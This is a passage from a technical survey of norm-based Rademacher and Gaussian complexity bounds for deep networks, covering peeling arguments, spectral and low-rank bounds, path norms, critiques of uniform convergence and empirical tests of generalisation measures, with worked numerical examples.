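Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the complexity of such networks by removing layers from the output down, a method known as peeling. Suppose each W_j has Frobenius norm at most M_j. The output layer W_D is a single row, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the best match to given signs is at most M_D times the length of the vector Σs_i σ(W_{D−1}u(x_i)), where u(x) is the input to layer D − 1. Four steps then remove layer D − 1:

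1. ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c ≥ 0, so the length of each row w of W_{D−1} comes out of σ. The squared length of the vector is then a sum over hidden units of ‖w‖² times the squared match of the same unit with its weights rescaled to length 1.
2. The squared row lengths sum to at most M²_{D−1}, so the total is largest when one unit, the one with the best match, has the whole budget. The number of units drops out of the bound here.
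3. This leaves the largest absolute value |Σs_i σ(w·u(x_i))| over single units with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. It is at most the supremum of the sum plus the supremum of its negative. These have equal means, so removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2.
4. Scalar contraction removes σ, and Cauchy–Schwarz leaves the length of Σs_i u(x_i), which is the original expression one layer lower.

After D − 1 rounds only the inputs remain. If they have length at most B, and M is the product of all the M_j, then

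$$\hat R_S \;\le\; 2^{D-1}\,\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The contraction has constant 1, so the exponential factor comes entirely from the absolute value, which appears at every hidden layer. With an activation such as tanh, for which σ(−z) = −σ(z), negating a unit's weights negates its output, so the absolute value adds no factor. Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound without the exponential factor for such activations when the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit is limited. For ReLU, they gave an example with three sample points in which adding a layer raises the complexity by a twelfth. This rules out a proof in which each layer leaves the complexity unchanged, but one small increase does not show that the growth must be exponential.

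### Which norms make the width disappear

The second step works because the Frobenius norm limits the weights of all units in a layer jointly. If the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights is limited separately, the width matters again in networks with three or more layers. For example, one hidden unit can be replaced with 100 identical copies that a unit in the next layer averages. The function stays the same, but the averaging unit's 100 weights of 1/100 form a vector of length only 0.1. Each repetition with a further layer divides the product of the norms by ten, so a class with a tiny norm product can still contain very complicated functions. Under a Frobenius limit, the 100 copies make their own layer's norm ten times larger, which cancels the reduction.

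A limit on the sum of absolute incoming weights does not have this problem, because 100 weights of 1/100 still sum to 1. Neyshabur and colleagues showed that, for layered networks, this limit is equivalent to limiting the path norm. The path norm multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output and adds up the products. Large weights do not increase it if they are on no route to the output, and the bound it gives does not depend on width.

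Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, for this kind of norm, every function has a minimum-norm network in which each hidden unit feeds only one later unit. Minimising the norm therefore does not favour networks that reuse features, although reuse is much of the purpose of a shared representation.

### Peeling inside an exponential

The factor 2^{D−1} disappeared two years later. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the same four steps but applied them to the exponential of the best match. Let Z be the supremum of Σs_i f(x_i). By Jensen's inequality, for any λ > 0,

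$$n\hat R_S = \mathbb{E}Z \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

Peeling a layer now puts its norm inside the exponential and the factor of 2 in front of it. After all the layers are gone,

$$n\hat R_S\;\le\;\frac{D\ln 2}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\exp\Bigl(\lambda M\Bigl\|\sum_{i=1}^n s_ix_i\Bigr\|\Bigr).$$

The logarithm has turned 2^D into D ln 2. The length of Σs_i x_i has mean at most √(Σ‖x_i‖²), and it stays close to that mean because flipping one sign changes it by at most 2‖x_i‖. The second term is therefore at most M√(Σ‖x_i‖²) + λM²Σ‖x_i‖²/2, and the best λ gives

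$$\hat R_S\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\bigl(\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot D}+1\bigr)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}.$$

For ten layers, the factor that depends on depth falls from 512 to 4.7. The bound is larger when the representation is learned than when it is fixed. For a fixed representation with vectors of length at most 1, linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ 5 have complexity at most 0.05 when n = 10,000. If nine hidden layers, each of Frobenius norm at most 1, compute the representation and are trained on the same data, the bound rises to 0.24.

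Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result for networks that limit the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit. If K is the product of these limits across layers and the d input coordinates lie between −B and B, a network of depth D has complexity at most 2KB√(D + 1 + ln d)/√n on n samples. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) give a lower bound in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*. Two ReLU units can compute σ(x_j) − σ(−x_j) = x_j, so the class contains simple linear functions. Its complexity is therefore at least K/(2√2·√n) when the inputs are ±1. For ten layers and 784 such inputs, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 24 for any K.

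The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) contrasts the norm-based bound with one based on network size, which grows as width times depth over √n. For width 512, ten layers and a million examples, the size-based bound is about 5 before constants. The norm-based bound is smaller only if K is below about 1,250, an average factor of about 2 per layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) finds a comparable explicit dependence on depth for function spaces built layer by layer. In almost all cases, this dependence is at most √D or D up to logarithmic factors, depending on a parameter of the space.

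### The same network with two sets of norms

For ten layers, inputs of length 1 and a million examples, the formula depends only on the Frobenius norms. The last column shows the bound multiplied by √(2 ln(2n)), the worst-case factor for converting a Rademacher bound into a Gaussian one, which is 5.4 here.

| Frobenius norm of each layer | Product M | Older bound, with 2^{D−1} | Bound with √D | After conversion to normal variables |
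|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59,049 | 30,000 | 279 | 1,500 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 0.029 | 0.16 |

For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the bound on the generalisation gap is twice the complexity. The bound is about 0.06, which is useful, when each of the ten layers has norm 1.2. It becomes vacuous when the norms reach about 1.6, and at norms of 3 it is 558, about 9,500 times its value at 1.2. The logarithmic factor increases the bound as much as raising all ten norms from 1.2 to 1.42.

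Weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of all squared weights, also affects this product of norms. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next by it leaves the function unchanged, so we can make the layers' Frobenius norms equal. If the squared weights in ten layers sum to 90, each layer then has a norm of 3. If they sum to 14.4, each has a norm of 1.2.

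A Frobenius norm of 1.2 is very small for a layer that carries a representation. A layer that passes k orthogonal directions without shrinking them has a norm of at least √k, which is 1.41 for two directions, 3 for nine and 22.6 for 512. A sharper proof cannot remove the product of the layers' norms from the bound, because Golowich and colleagues constructed networks showing that the complexity of the class is at least of order MB/√n. Here M is the product of the limits on the layers' norms, B is the limit on the input norm, and n is the sample size.

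The remaining factor of √D, where D is the depth, can be removed if the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is bounded and the product of their spectral norms is not too small. At least one of the early layers must then be close to a rank-one matrix. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix barely changes the output, and turns the network into a shallow network with a single output, followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable. The resulting bound does not depend on depth, but it falls only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. With a million examples, a Frobenius product of 6.2 at every depth and a spectral product of 1, it is tighter than the bound with √D only beyond about 1,800 layers, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every layer instead has a Frobenius norm of 1.2, the Frobenius product grows with depth, and the new bound is never tighter at this sample size.

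The proof uses the composition bound with a factor of ln^(3/2) n, which Chu and Raginsky's chain rule later removed. Golowich and colleagues remark that ln n times the Gaussian complexity Ĝ can replace ln^(3/2) n times the Rademacher complexity R̂. With a million examples, the Gaussian version gives the smaller bound unless Ĝ is more than about 3.7 times R̂.

### Peeling with normal variables

The conversion in the last column of the table is unnecessary for these networks. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(ax) = a·f(x) for every a ≥ 0. If we write each normal variable as g_i = s_i|g_i|, its magnitude can therefore move inside the network:

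$$\sum_{i=1}^n g_i f(x_i)=\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(|g_i|x_i).$$

The Gaussian complexity on the inputs x_i is thus the average, over the magnitudes, of the Rademacher complexity on the rescaled inputs |g_i|x_i. The bound of Golowich and colleagues holds for any inputs, so we can apply it for each set of magnitudes. It then contains √(Σg_i²‖x_i‖²), whose mean is at most √(Σ‖x_i‖²) by Jensen's inequality. The result is

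$$\hat G_S\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\bigl(\sqrt{2\ln2\cdot D}+1\bigr)\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2},$$

with exactly the same constant as for signs. The two values in the example stay at 279 and 0.029. The only remaining cost is the factor √(2π) in place of 2 in the generalisation theorem, which makes the complexity term 25% larger.

For an activation that does not scale in this way, contraction with the magnitudes held fixed can be used instead, as for the tanh network of Tripuraneni and colleagues. The bounds are equal because the final step of peeling leaves the length of a weighted sum of the inputs, which is about the same whether the weights are random signs or normal variables. This equality does not hold in general, since the bumps on single training points produce the full logarithmic gap.

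### Spectral norms through covering numbers

The product of Frobenius norms is wasteful when layers pass many directions. A matrix of width 512 whose singular values are all 1 preserves lengths exactly. Its spectral norm is 1, but ten such layers have a Frobenius product of 3.5 × 10¹³. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, replaced that product with a product of spectral norms and a correction that adds up over layers:

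$$A=\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^D\|W_j\|\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^D q_j^{2/3}\Bigr)^{3/2},\qquad q_j=\frac{\text{sum of the row lengths of }W_j-W_j^0}{\|W_j\|}.$$

Here ‖W_j‖ is the spectral norm, and W_j⁰ is a reference matrix fixed before training. It can be zero, the initial weights, or the identity for a residual network, whose layers make small changes to their input. As with the linear predictors centred on w_0, the bound depends partly on how far the weights are from their reference matrices, not only on their size.

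The proof uses a covering number for each layer. If the rows of W_j − W_j⁰ have total length a and the inputs to the layer have total squared length b², then the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the layer's possible outputs is at most about a²b²/ε² times a logarithm of the width. The earlier layers increase b by at most a factor of the product of their spectral norms, and the later layers increase an error made at layer j by at most the product of theirs. Layer j therefore contributes a term of the form c_j²/ε_j² to the logarithm of the network's covering number, where c_j is proportional to q_j times the product of all the layers' spectral norms and ε_j is the error that layer j adds to the output.

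The errors ε_j must sum to ε. Making ε_j proportional to c_j^(2/3) minimises the bound on the log covering number, which becomes (Σc_j^(2/3))³/ε². This explains the unusual exponents. Dudley's entropy integral then turns the covering number bound into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. The same integral bounds Gaussian complexity, so the choice of noise changes bounds derived this way only by constants.

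With ten layers of width 512, singular values of 1, reference matrices of zero and a million inputs of length 1, the resulting term is about 16 before constants and logarithms. The peeling bound is about 10¹¹. Both are vacuous, but they differ by ten orders of magnitude. If each layer instead has a single nonzero row, every q_j is 1 and the depth factor is D^(3/2) ≈ 32, compared with 4.7 for peeling. Golowich and colleagues showed that the complexity of a class limited only by spectral norms grows as the square root of the width, so spectral norms alone cannot give a width-independent bound.

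### Margins and the AlexNet experiments

The classification bound of Bartlett and colleagues has two main terms. One is the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, where the margin is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. The other is of order A·√(Σ‖x_i‖²)/(γn), up to logarithmic factors. Because the proof covers the whole output vector at once, the bound doesn't depend explicitly on the number of classes.

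Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so raw margins are of little use for comparing networks. When the layer's reference matrix is zero, this doubling also doubles the spectral complexity A. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divided each margin by A·√(Σ‖x_i‖²)/n before comparing networks.

"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" (2017) reports experiments on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained by stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar whether the labels were correct or random. After normalisation by the network's spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller with random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the gap between test and training error had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed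 the growth.

Normalised margins were much larger on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10. Margins on CIFAR-100 were similar to those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which is consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. Weight decay hardly changed the margins or the test error.

In 2017 these experiments were good evidence that a norm-based quantity could increase with the difficulty of a task. They compared the shapes of distributions for one architecture and left out the logarithmic terms, so they did not show that the bound was below 1. Later tests across many trained networks gave less support to such measures.

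### Rank, and constants that multiply with depth

Trained networks often have weight matrices of approximately low rank, which should make them simpler. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, explain why bounds obtained by peeling do not reflect this. For matrices W with spectral norm at most 1, peeling uses the largest length of WΣg_i x_i. A rank-one W can attain this maximum because it only has to preserve the single vector Σg_i x_i, so restricting the class to rank-one matrices does not change the value.

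The vector-valued complexity has a separate normal variable for each output coordinate, so a matrix must have high rank to match the noise well. For a linear layer with h outputs, rank at most r, spectral norm at most 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the complexity over n examples is at most √(rh/n). With h = 512 and a million examples, this bound is 0.51 at full rank, 0.07 at rank 10 and 0.02 at rank 1.

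To pass from one layer to many, Pinto and colleagues apply Maurer's chain rule once per layer. Each application multiplies the complexity of the layers below by C_1‖W_j‖ and adds a term with the diameter of the lower layers' output set. The ranks of different layers then add instead of multiplying, and for inputs of length at most 1 the bound is of order

$$C_1^{D}\Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^D\|W_j\|\Bigr)\,D\,r\sqrt{\frac hn}.$$

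With ten layers of rank 10, width 512, spectral norms of 1 and a million examples, the new bound is 2.3 without the factor C_1^D. The peeling bound is about 316 before constants, since the Frobenius norms can be as large as √10. Pinto and colleagues calculate that Bartlett and colleagues' covering bound is of order √(D³rh/n) for the same class. This is also 2.3 here, because the two formulas agree when r = D. The new bound is smaller for lower ranks.

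A factor of √r in their bound is easy to remove. It comes from their estimate of the diameter, but the norm of a network's output is at most the norm of its input times the product of the spectral norms, whatever the rank. The diameter is therefore at most twice that product times √(Σ‖x_i‖²), so r√h in the bound becomes √(rh), and the value in the example falls from 2.3 to 0.72.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, estimate that the chain rule's constant, C_1, is at least 11. At that value, nine applications multiply the first layer's term by about 2.4 billion. The logarithm from using normal variables is negligible by comparison. Using the chain rule with random signs would not help, because its constants also multiply. Pinto and colleagues conjecture that the factor is an artefact of the proof, like the 2^D in the first peeling bounds,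 but nobody has yet removed it from this argument.

Ledent and colleagues avoid it by using covering numbers. They measure each matrix by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values. As p approaches 0, this sum counts the nonzero singular values and so gives the rank. At p = 2 it is the squared Frobenius norm. Their bound holds for all choices of p at once, with a separate p for each layer, so it can use rank for some layers and norm for others.

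For small p, the number of examples needed grows as hrD², up to logarithms, and the product of spectral norms has an exponent close to zero. In the running example the bound is 0.72 before constants and logarithms, the same as the corrected chain-rule bound. It doesn't include C_1^D, but it has more logarithmic factors.

Small values of p also arise in training. For a network without activations, Ledent and colleagues recall that minimising the sum of squared weights over D layers is equivalent to penalising the product matrix with p = 2/D. With ten layers, p = 0.2, which strongly favours low rank.

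In a two-class problem, the top layers of a trained classifier often collapse to rank one, a pattern known as neural collapse. The layers above the first rank-one layer then compute a Lipschitz function of one number, and Pinto and colleagues note that they add little to the bound. With ten classes, the collapsed layers have rank nine, so this argument no longer applies.

### Path norms measured from initialisation

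For networks with one hidden layer, bounds on this pattern have become small enough to calculate. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with distance from the starting weights. If hidden unit j has incoming weights w_j, starting weights w_j⁰ and output weight v_j, their measure for a single output is

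$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j^0\|.$$

A unit adds to κ only if training has moved it and its output weight is nonzero. Suppose every output weight is 1/√m and training moves only one of the m units, by a distance of 1. Then κ is 1/√m, whereas the product of Frobenius norms used in earlier bounds is 1.

Consider the class in which the output weights have length at most V and the hidden weights move by at most ρ in Frobenius norm, and let κ_max be the largest κ in it. For ReLU units, the theorem states that

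$$\hat R_S\le\frac Vn\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\sigma(w_j^0\!\cdot x_i)^2}+\frac{\kappa_{\max}}n\Bigl[(2+\sqrt5)\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}+c_m\sqrt{\bigl\|\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\bigr\|}\,\Bigr].$$

The first term is the complexity of a linear predictor on the network's features before training. The rest comes from changing those features. To bound it, Lei and Xie treat units whose weights have barely moved separately and group the others by distance moved into shells whose radii double. Within each shell, they divide the change in a unit's output by the distance moved, which gives a class of bounded complexity. Taking the maximum over all units and shells adds only a logarithm. The method works for any Lipschitz activation because it doesn't use the scaling property of ReLU.

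The width m enters the bound's term for changing the features through c_m, which grows as the square root of a logarithm. When m rises from 64 to 262,144, c_m rises from 7.8 to 11.5. Several earlier bounds contain an explicit factor of √m, which would rise from 8 to 512 over the same range.

Lei and Xie state that the quantity corresponding to the first term does not grow with the width m under Kaiming initialisation, a standard way of drawing the starting weights. This is true if the variance of the hidden weights is proportional to 1/m. In the common form of the method, the variance is 2/d for d inputs, and the term grows as √m when V stays fixed. With m = 262,144, d = 1,024, n = 13,007, inputs of length 1 and V = 1.4, the term is about 0.2, and it enters the bound on the gap twice.

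For ReLU networks with a single output, Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound. It has the same two main terms as the upper bound, but with smaller constants and with ρ − r_0 in place of ρ, where r_0 is the length of the shortest initial weight vector w_j⁰ and ρ must be at least r_0. They describe the upper bound as tight up to a constant factor in the abstract, but only up to a logarithmic factor in the main text. The weaker claim is safer because c_m appears only in the upper bound.

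The experiments trained two-layer ReLU networks on two-class problems: 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 for the digits and from 64 to 131,072 for CIFAR-10, with five random seeds. With all constants included, only the new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets. The widest network had about 268 million weights. The tasks are easy, the inputs were scaled to length 1, and guessing gives an error of about 50%, so a value just below 1 guarantees very little. Still, the result shows that a complexity bound can be non-vacuous even when a network has thousands of times more weights than examples.

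The table shows only the explicit dependence on depth and width. The norm products in the first five rows can also grow exponentially with depth.

| Bound | Measure of the weights | Proof tool | Depth D | Width | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | Peeling | 2^{D−1} | None | Signs |
| Golowich and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | Peeling inside an exponential | √D | None | Signs; normal variables give the same bound |
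| Golowich and colleagues | Product of largest absolute row sums | Peeling inside an exponential | √(D + ln d) for d inputs | None | Signs |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Product of spectral norms, with row lengths | Covering numbers | D^{3/2} for similar layers | Logarithm | Signs; normal variables give the same order |
| Pinto and colleagues | Product of spectral norms, with rank | Maurer's chain rule | D·C_1^D | Square root | Normal variables |
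| Ledent and colleagues, small p | Rank, with a weak dependence on spectral norms | Covering numbers | D | Square root | Either |
| Lei and Xie | Path norm from initialisation | Shells of distance moved | One hidden layer only | √(ln m), plus the term for the initial features | Signs |

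## What the bounds say about trained networks

A network's error can be certified by testing it on held-out data. With 10,000 fresh examples, the error margin is 0.012 at the 95% level, however large the network is. Rademacher and Gaussian bounds are therefore mainly useful for explaining why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. Most of these bounds explain little as they stand, because their values are too large. A University of Washington course in autumn 2025 taught that such bounds are "rarely non-trivial" for real values, meaning rarely below 1.

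### Random labels

The modern debate began when Zhang et al. (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random ones and trained standard networks as usual. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but only about 10% accuracy on new images, which is chance level. On ImageNet, a network trained on random labels reached about 95% training accuracy. With the true CIFAR-10 labels, one of the networks reached about 86% test accuracy without weight decay or data augmentation and about 89% with both, so these regularisers were not the main reason for its accuracy.

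A class of ±1 classifiers that can fit every labelling of the sample has a Rademacher complexity of 1, the maximum, so the bound on its generalisation gap is vacuous whether the noise is Rademacher or Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than most image networks have.

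The argument against uniform bounds is that they cannot explain why networks of a standard architecture generalise. According to this argument, a uniform bound must cover every network that training might return, and these networks can fit any labels, so the bound for the whole architecture is vacuous.

The conclusion does not follow, because the bound can be restricted to networks with small norms, or to those close to their initial weights, and it can count errors at a margin. Training on real labels may end in a much smaller class than training on random ones. In the AlexNet experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, the normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels, which supports this explanation.

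In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks on increasingly large samples of handwritten digits and calculated several norm-based bounds. The test error fell as the sample size n grew, but some of the bounds rose. With more data, the weights moved further from their starting point, and the norms grew faster than the factor 1/√n shrank.

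### A class that contains only trained classifiers

The smallest class that a uniform bound could use contains only the classifiers that training returns on typical samples. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems, including a linear one, in which even this class is too rich for the bound to be useful.

Let the sample have n = 10,000 points, each with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input x has one signal coordinate, equal to y/√(2n), and a million noise coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance one millionth. The learner's weight vector w is the sum of y_i x_i over the sample. The classifier is right on a point when y(w·x) is positive.

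On a new point, the signal contributes 0.5 to y(w·x) and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 0.1, so the error rate is about 3 in 10 million. On a training point, w also contains a copy of that point's noise vector, which adds about 1 and raises the total to about 1.5.

Reversing the signs of the noise coordinates for any subset of the training points gives a sample exactly as probable as the original. A classifier trained on this altered sample gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on the original version of each point in the subset, which is a mistake, but is still right on the other points. So for any pattern of mistakes on the original sample, some trained classifier makes exactly those mistakes, even though nearly all these classifiers are almost perfect on new data. The Rademacher complexity of their losses is therefore about ½, and the bound is about 1.

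Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same behaviour in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified the moved points, although the altered sample was as typical as the original.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this result is limited to classifiers whose error on a sample is much higher than their expected error, and a one-sided bound can ignore such classifiers. In the example, each classifier's expected error is only 3 in 10 million, so it cannot exceed the sample error by more than that. A one-sided uniform bound therefore exists, but it has little practical value because it assumes that trained classifiers have low expected error, which the bound was supposed to prove.

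One-sided bounds can fail as well. In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) studied linear regression with a few useful features and a huge number of nearly useless ones, whose variances sum to λ. The learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits the noisy training data exactly. Its expected loss approaches the best possible as the sample size n grows, provided λ also grows but more slowly than n. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the largest one-sided gap over all weight vectors no longer than the learner's still grows without limit, and Ebtekar and colleagues proved it. The gap is at least of order √(n/λ) times the variance of the label noise. For n = 10,000 and λ = 100, that is about ten times the noise variance, although the learned predictor is close to optimal.

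Zhou and colleagues also found that the bound converges to the right value if it covers only the weight vectors in the ball that fit the training data exactly. The members of the ball with the largest gaps do not fit the data, so training would never return them. This is still a uniform bound, but the standard Rademacher theorem does not give it, because the class depends on the training labels.

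### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound can be far above 1 and still be informative if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They stopped every network at the same low training loss, so that differences in test error reflected differences in the generalisation gap. They calculated more than 40 measures for each network and compared how each measure ranked the networks with their ranking by generalisation gap.

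Many norm-based measures did badly, and some ranked the networks in nearly the wrong order. Measures of flatness, which are based on how far the weights can be perturbed before the training loss rises, did better. This weakens the earlier evidence from AlexNet, which compared correct with random labels, because separating those two extremes is much easier than ranking networks that all learned real labels.

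An average over many comparisons can hide systematic failures. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore compared networks that differed in a single setting and scored each measure by its worst result over all such changes. By this standard no measure did better than chance, because each reliably predicted the wrong direction for some setting. A measure that captured the cause of generalisation should not fail in this way, but one that fails only when the width changes, for example, could still be useful for networks of equal width. Both studies used convolutional networks on small images, so their rankings may not carry over to large pretrained representations.

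Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Margin and norm bounds are of this kind. The same training set and network can arise under one distribution where the network is right on new data and under another where it does no better than guessing. The bound has the same value in both cases, so if it is valid in the second, it is loose in the first. A tight bound therefore needs an assumption about the data or the algorithm.

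Bounds that count possible models have so far given non-vacuous guarantees for larger networks than Rademacher bounds have. If a code fixed before training can describe the trained model in b bits, a union bound over all descriptions limits the generalisation gap to √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, for losses between 0 and 1. With b = 5,000, n = 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.19. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) uses compression in this way. Such a bound does not use random signs or normal variables, because the class is countable and the code supplies the weights for the union bound.

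### A Rademacher bound for a convolutional network

*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports what it describes as the first non-vacuous Rademacher bound for a convolutional network. The network was trained on 12,665 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, a dense layer and sigmoid activations.

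For M classes and a margin γ, the error rate is at most the fraction of training images with a margin of γ or less, plus 4M/γ times the complexity, plus confidence terms. Truong's complexity is the expected size of the largest output coordinate of (1/n)Σs_i f(x_i), and its calculated value was 0.00504. With M = 2 and γ = 0.5, the complexity term is 0.081 and the confidence terms are 0.033. The full bound is 0.121 at the 95% level, so training images with small margins contribute about 0.007. The measured test error was 0.00095. The bound is over 100 times larger, but it would still be a real guarantee, because always guessing the more common digit would give an error of about 47%.

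The sigmoid activations account for much of this. A sigmoid has Lipschitz constant ¼, so three layers divide the complexity term by 64. With ReLU activations and the same weight norms, the complexity term would be above 5.

The calculation also needs correcting. A sigmoid outputs ½ at zero, and Truong's contraction lemma adds a term for this constant at every layer. But the final theorem puts the term inside the product of the layers' factors, which makes it almost negligible. If the three layers contribute equal factors, adding the term at every layer raises the complexity to about 0.011 and the error bound to about 0.22.

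A larger doubt is that the formula sums only nine absolute weights per filter in the second convolutional layer. Each filter in such a layer usually takes input from all 32 channels of the layer below, so it has 288 weights, and the bound needs the sum of all their absolute values. If this network was built that way and the weights were similar across channels, the complexity term would be about 2.6 and the bound would be vacuous.

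Truong's separate theorem for ReLU networks cannot be right as printed. It allows a choice of matrix norm, and one choice gives a bound that falls as 1/n. A network that always outputs 1 violates this bound. For n = 10,000 and a single input coordinate, the bound is 0.0004, but the complexity by Truong's definition is about 0.008. The digit experiment does not depend on this theorem.

The evidence, including Lei and Xie's 2026 path-norm result for networks with one hidden layer, suggests that Rademacher bounds can fall below 1 for small networks on easy two-class problems. These bounds do not yet explain the performance of a deep network on ImageNet.

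### Gradient descent close to its starting point

We can prove in advance where gradient descent will go and bound the complexity of that region, rather than measure the norms of a trained network. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Li, Lei and colleagues did this for networks with L layers of width m, and bounded the expected logistic loss averaged over the steps of training.

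The inputs must have length 1, and training changes only the hidden layers. The main assumption concerns the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, calculated at the random starting weights. If we treat this gradient as a fixed list of features, a linear rule on those features must separate the two classes with margin γ. The width must be at least of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, apart from logarithms. Then the expected loss is at most of order

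$$\frac{L^6}{n\gamma^2},$$

again apart from logarithms. This falls as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n.

The proof starts by finding a reference network that has low training loss and weights near the starting weights. Each step of gradient descent either brings the weights closer to this reference or moves them away by an amount that the reference's loss controls. Every network reached during training therefore lies in a ball around the reference, so the uniform bound has to cover only that ball.

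Li and colleagues then write the difference between a network in the ball and the starting network as a sum over layers. Few ReLU units switch between on and off close to the starting weights, which limits the size of the matrices in this sum. If the ball has squared radius F, its Rademacher complexity is of order L²√(F/n). An earlier analysis, based on the spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues, gave 4^L·L·√(mF/n). The new bound removes the factor √m and, for ten layers, reduces the depth-dependent factor from about 10 million to 100.

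The last step uses the smoothness of the logistic loss to get a rate of 1/n when the training loss is close to zero, as in the faster rates of Watkins and colleagues.

The rate looks useful for small L and large γ, but the bound requires very wide layers. With L = 3, γ = 0.5 and n = 50,000, the rate is 0.06 and the required width is about 11 billion units per layer, both before constants and logarithms. With L = 10 and γ = 0.1, the required width is 10²⁴ and the rate falls below 1 only when n exceeds 100 million.

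The enormous width also means that the network's features hardly change during training. In the first case the weights move by about L/γ = 6, while each square hidden weight matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of about 11 billion, so the network behaves almost like a linear predictor on fixed features. The theorem is an advance on bounds that grow exponentially with depth, and it overcomes the objection that a uniform bound must cover the whole architecture. But it does so in a regime where the network learns almost no representation, so the bound includes little penalty for learning one.

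### Complexity of the gradients

Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, measure the richness of a network's gradients instead of its outputs. For each weight vector θ in a set Θ, they compute the gradient of the loss on each of the n training examples with respect to all p weights, stack these gradients into one vector, and divide it by √n. The loss gradient Gaussian width is the expected value of the largest inner product, over θ in Θ, between this vector and a standard normal vector with np coordinates. It equals √n times the vector-valued Gaussian complexity, with the gradient replacing the representation.

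To pass from gradients to losses, Banerjee and colleagues assume gradient domination. If θ* has the lowest expected loss in Θ, then for some constant c and some exponent α between 1 and 2, every θ in Θ must satisfy

$$\text{expected loss at }\theta-\text{expected loss at }\theta^*\;\le\; c\,\bigl\|\text{gradient of the expected loss at }\theta\bigr\|^{\alpha}.$$

A point with a small expected gradient then has nearly the lowest expected loss. Training makes the average gradient on the sample small. If the width is also small, this average is close to the expected gradient for every θ in Θ at once, so the expected gradient at the trained point is small too.

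The proof uses both random signs and normal variables. Symmetrisation leads to the expected length of a sum of gradients with random signs. Chaining and Talagrand's theorem then bound this expected length by the Gaussian width, much as in Maurer's chain rule.

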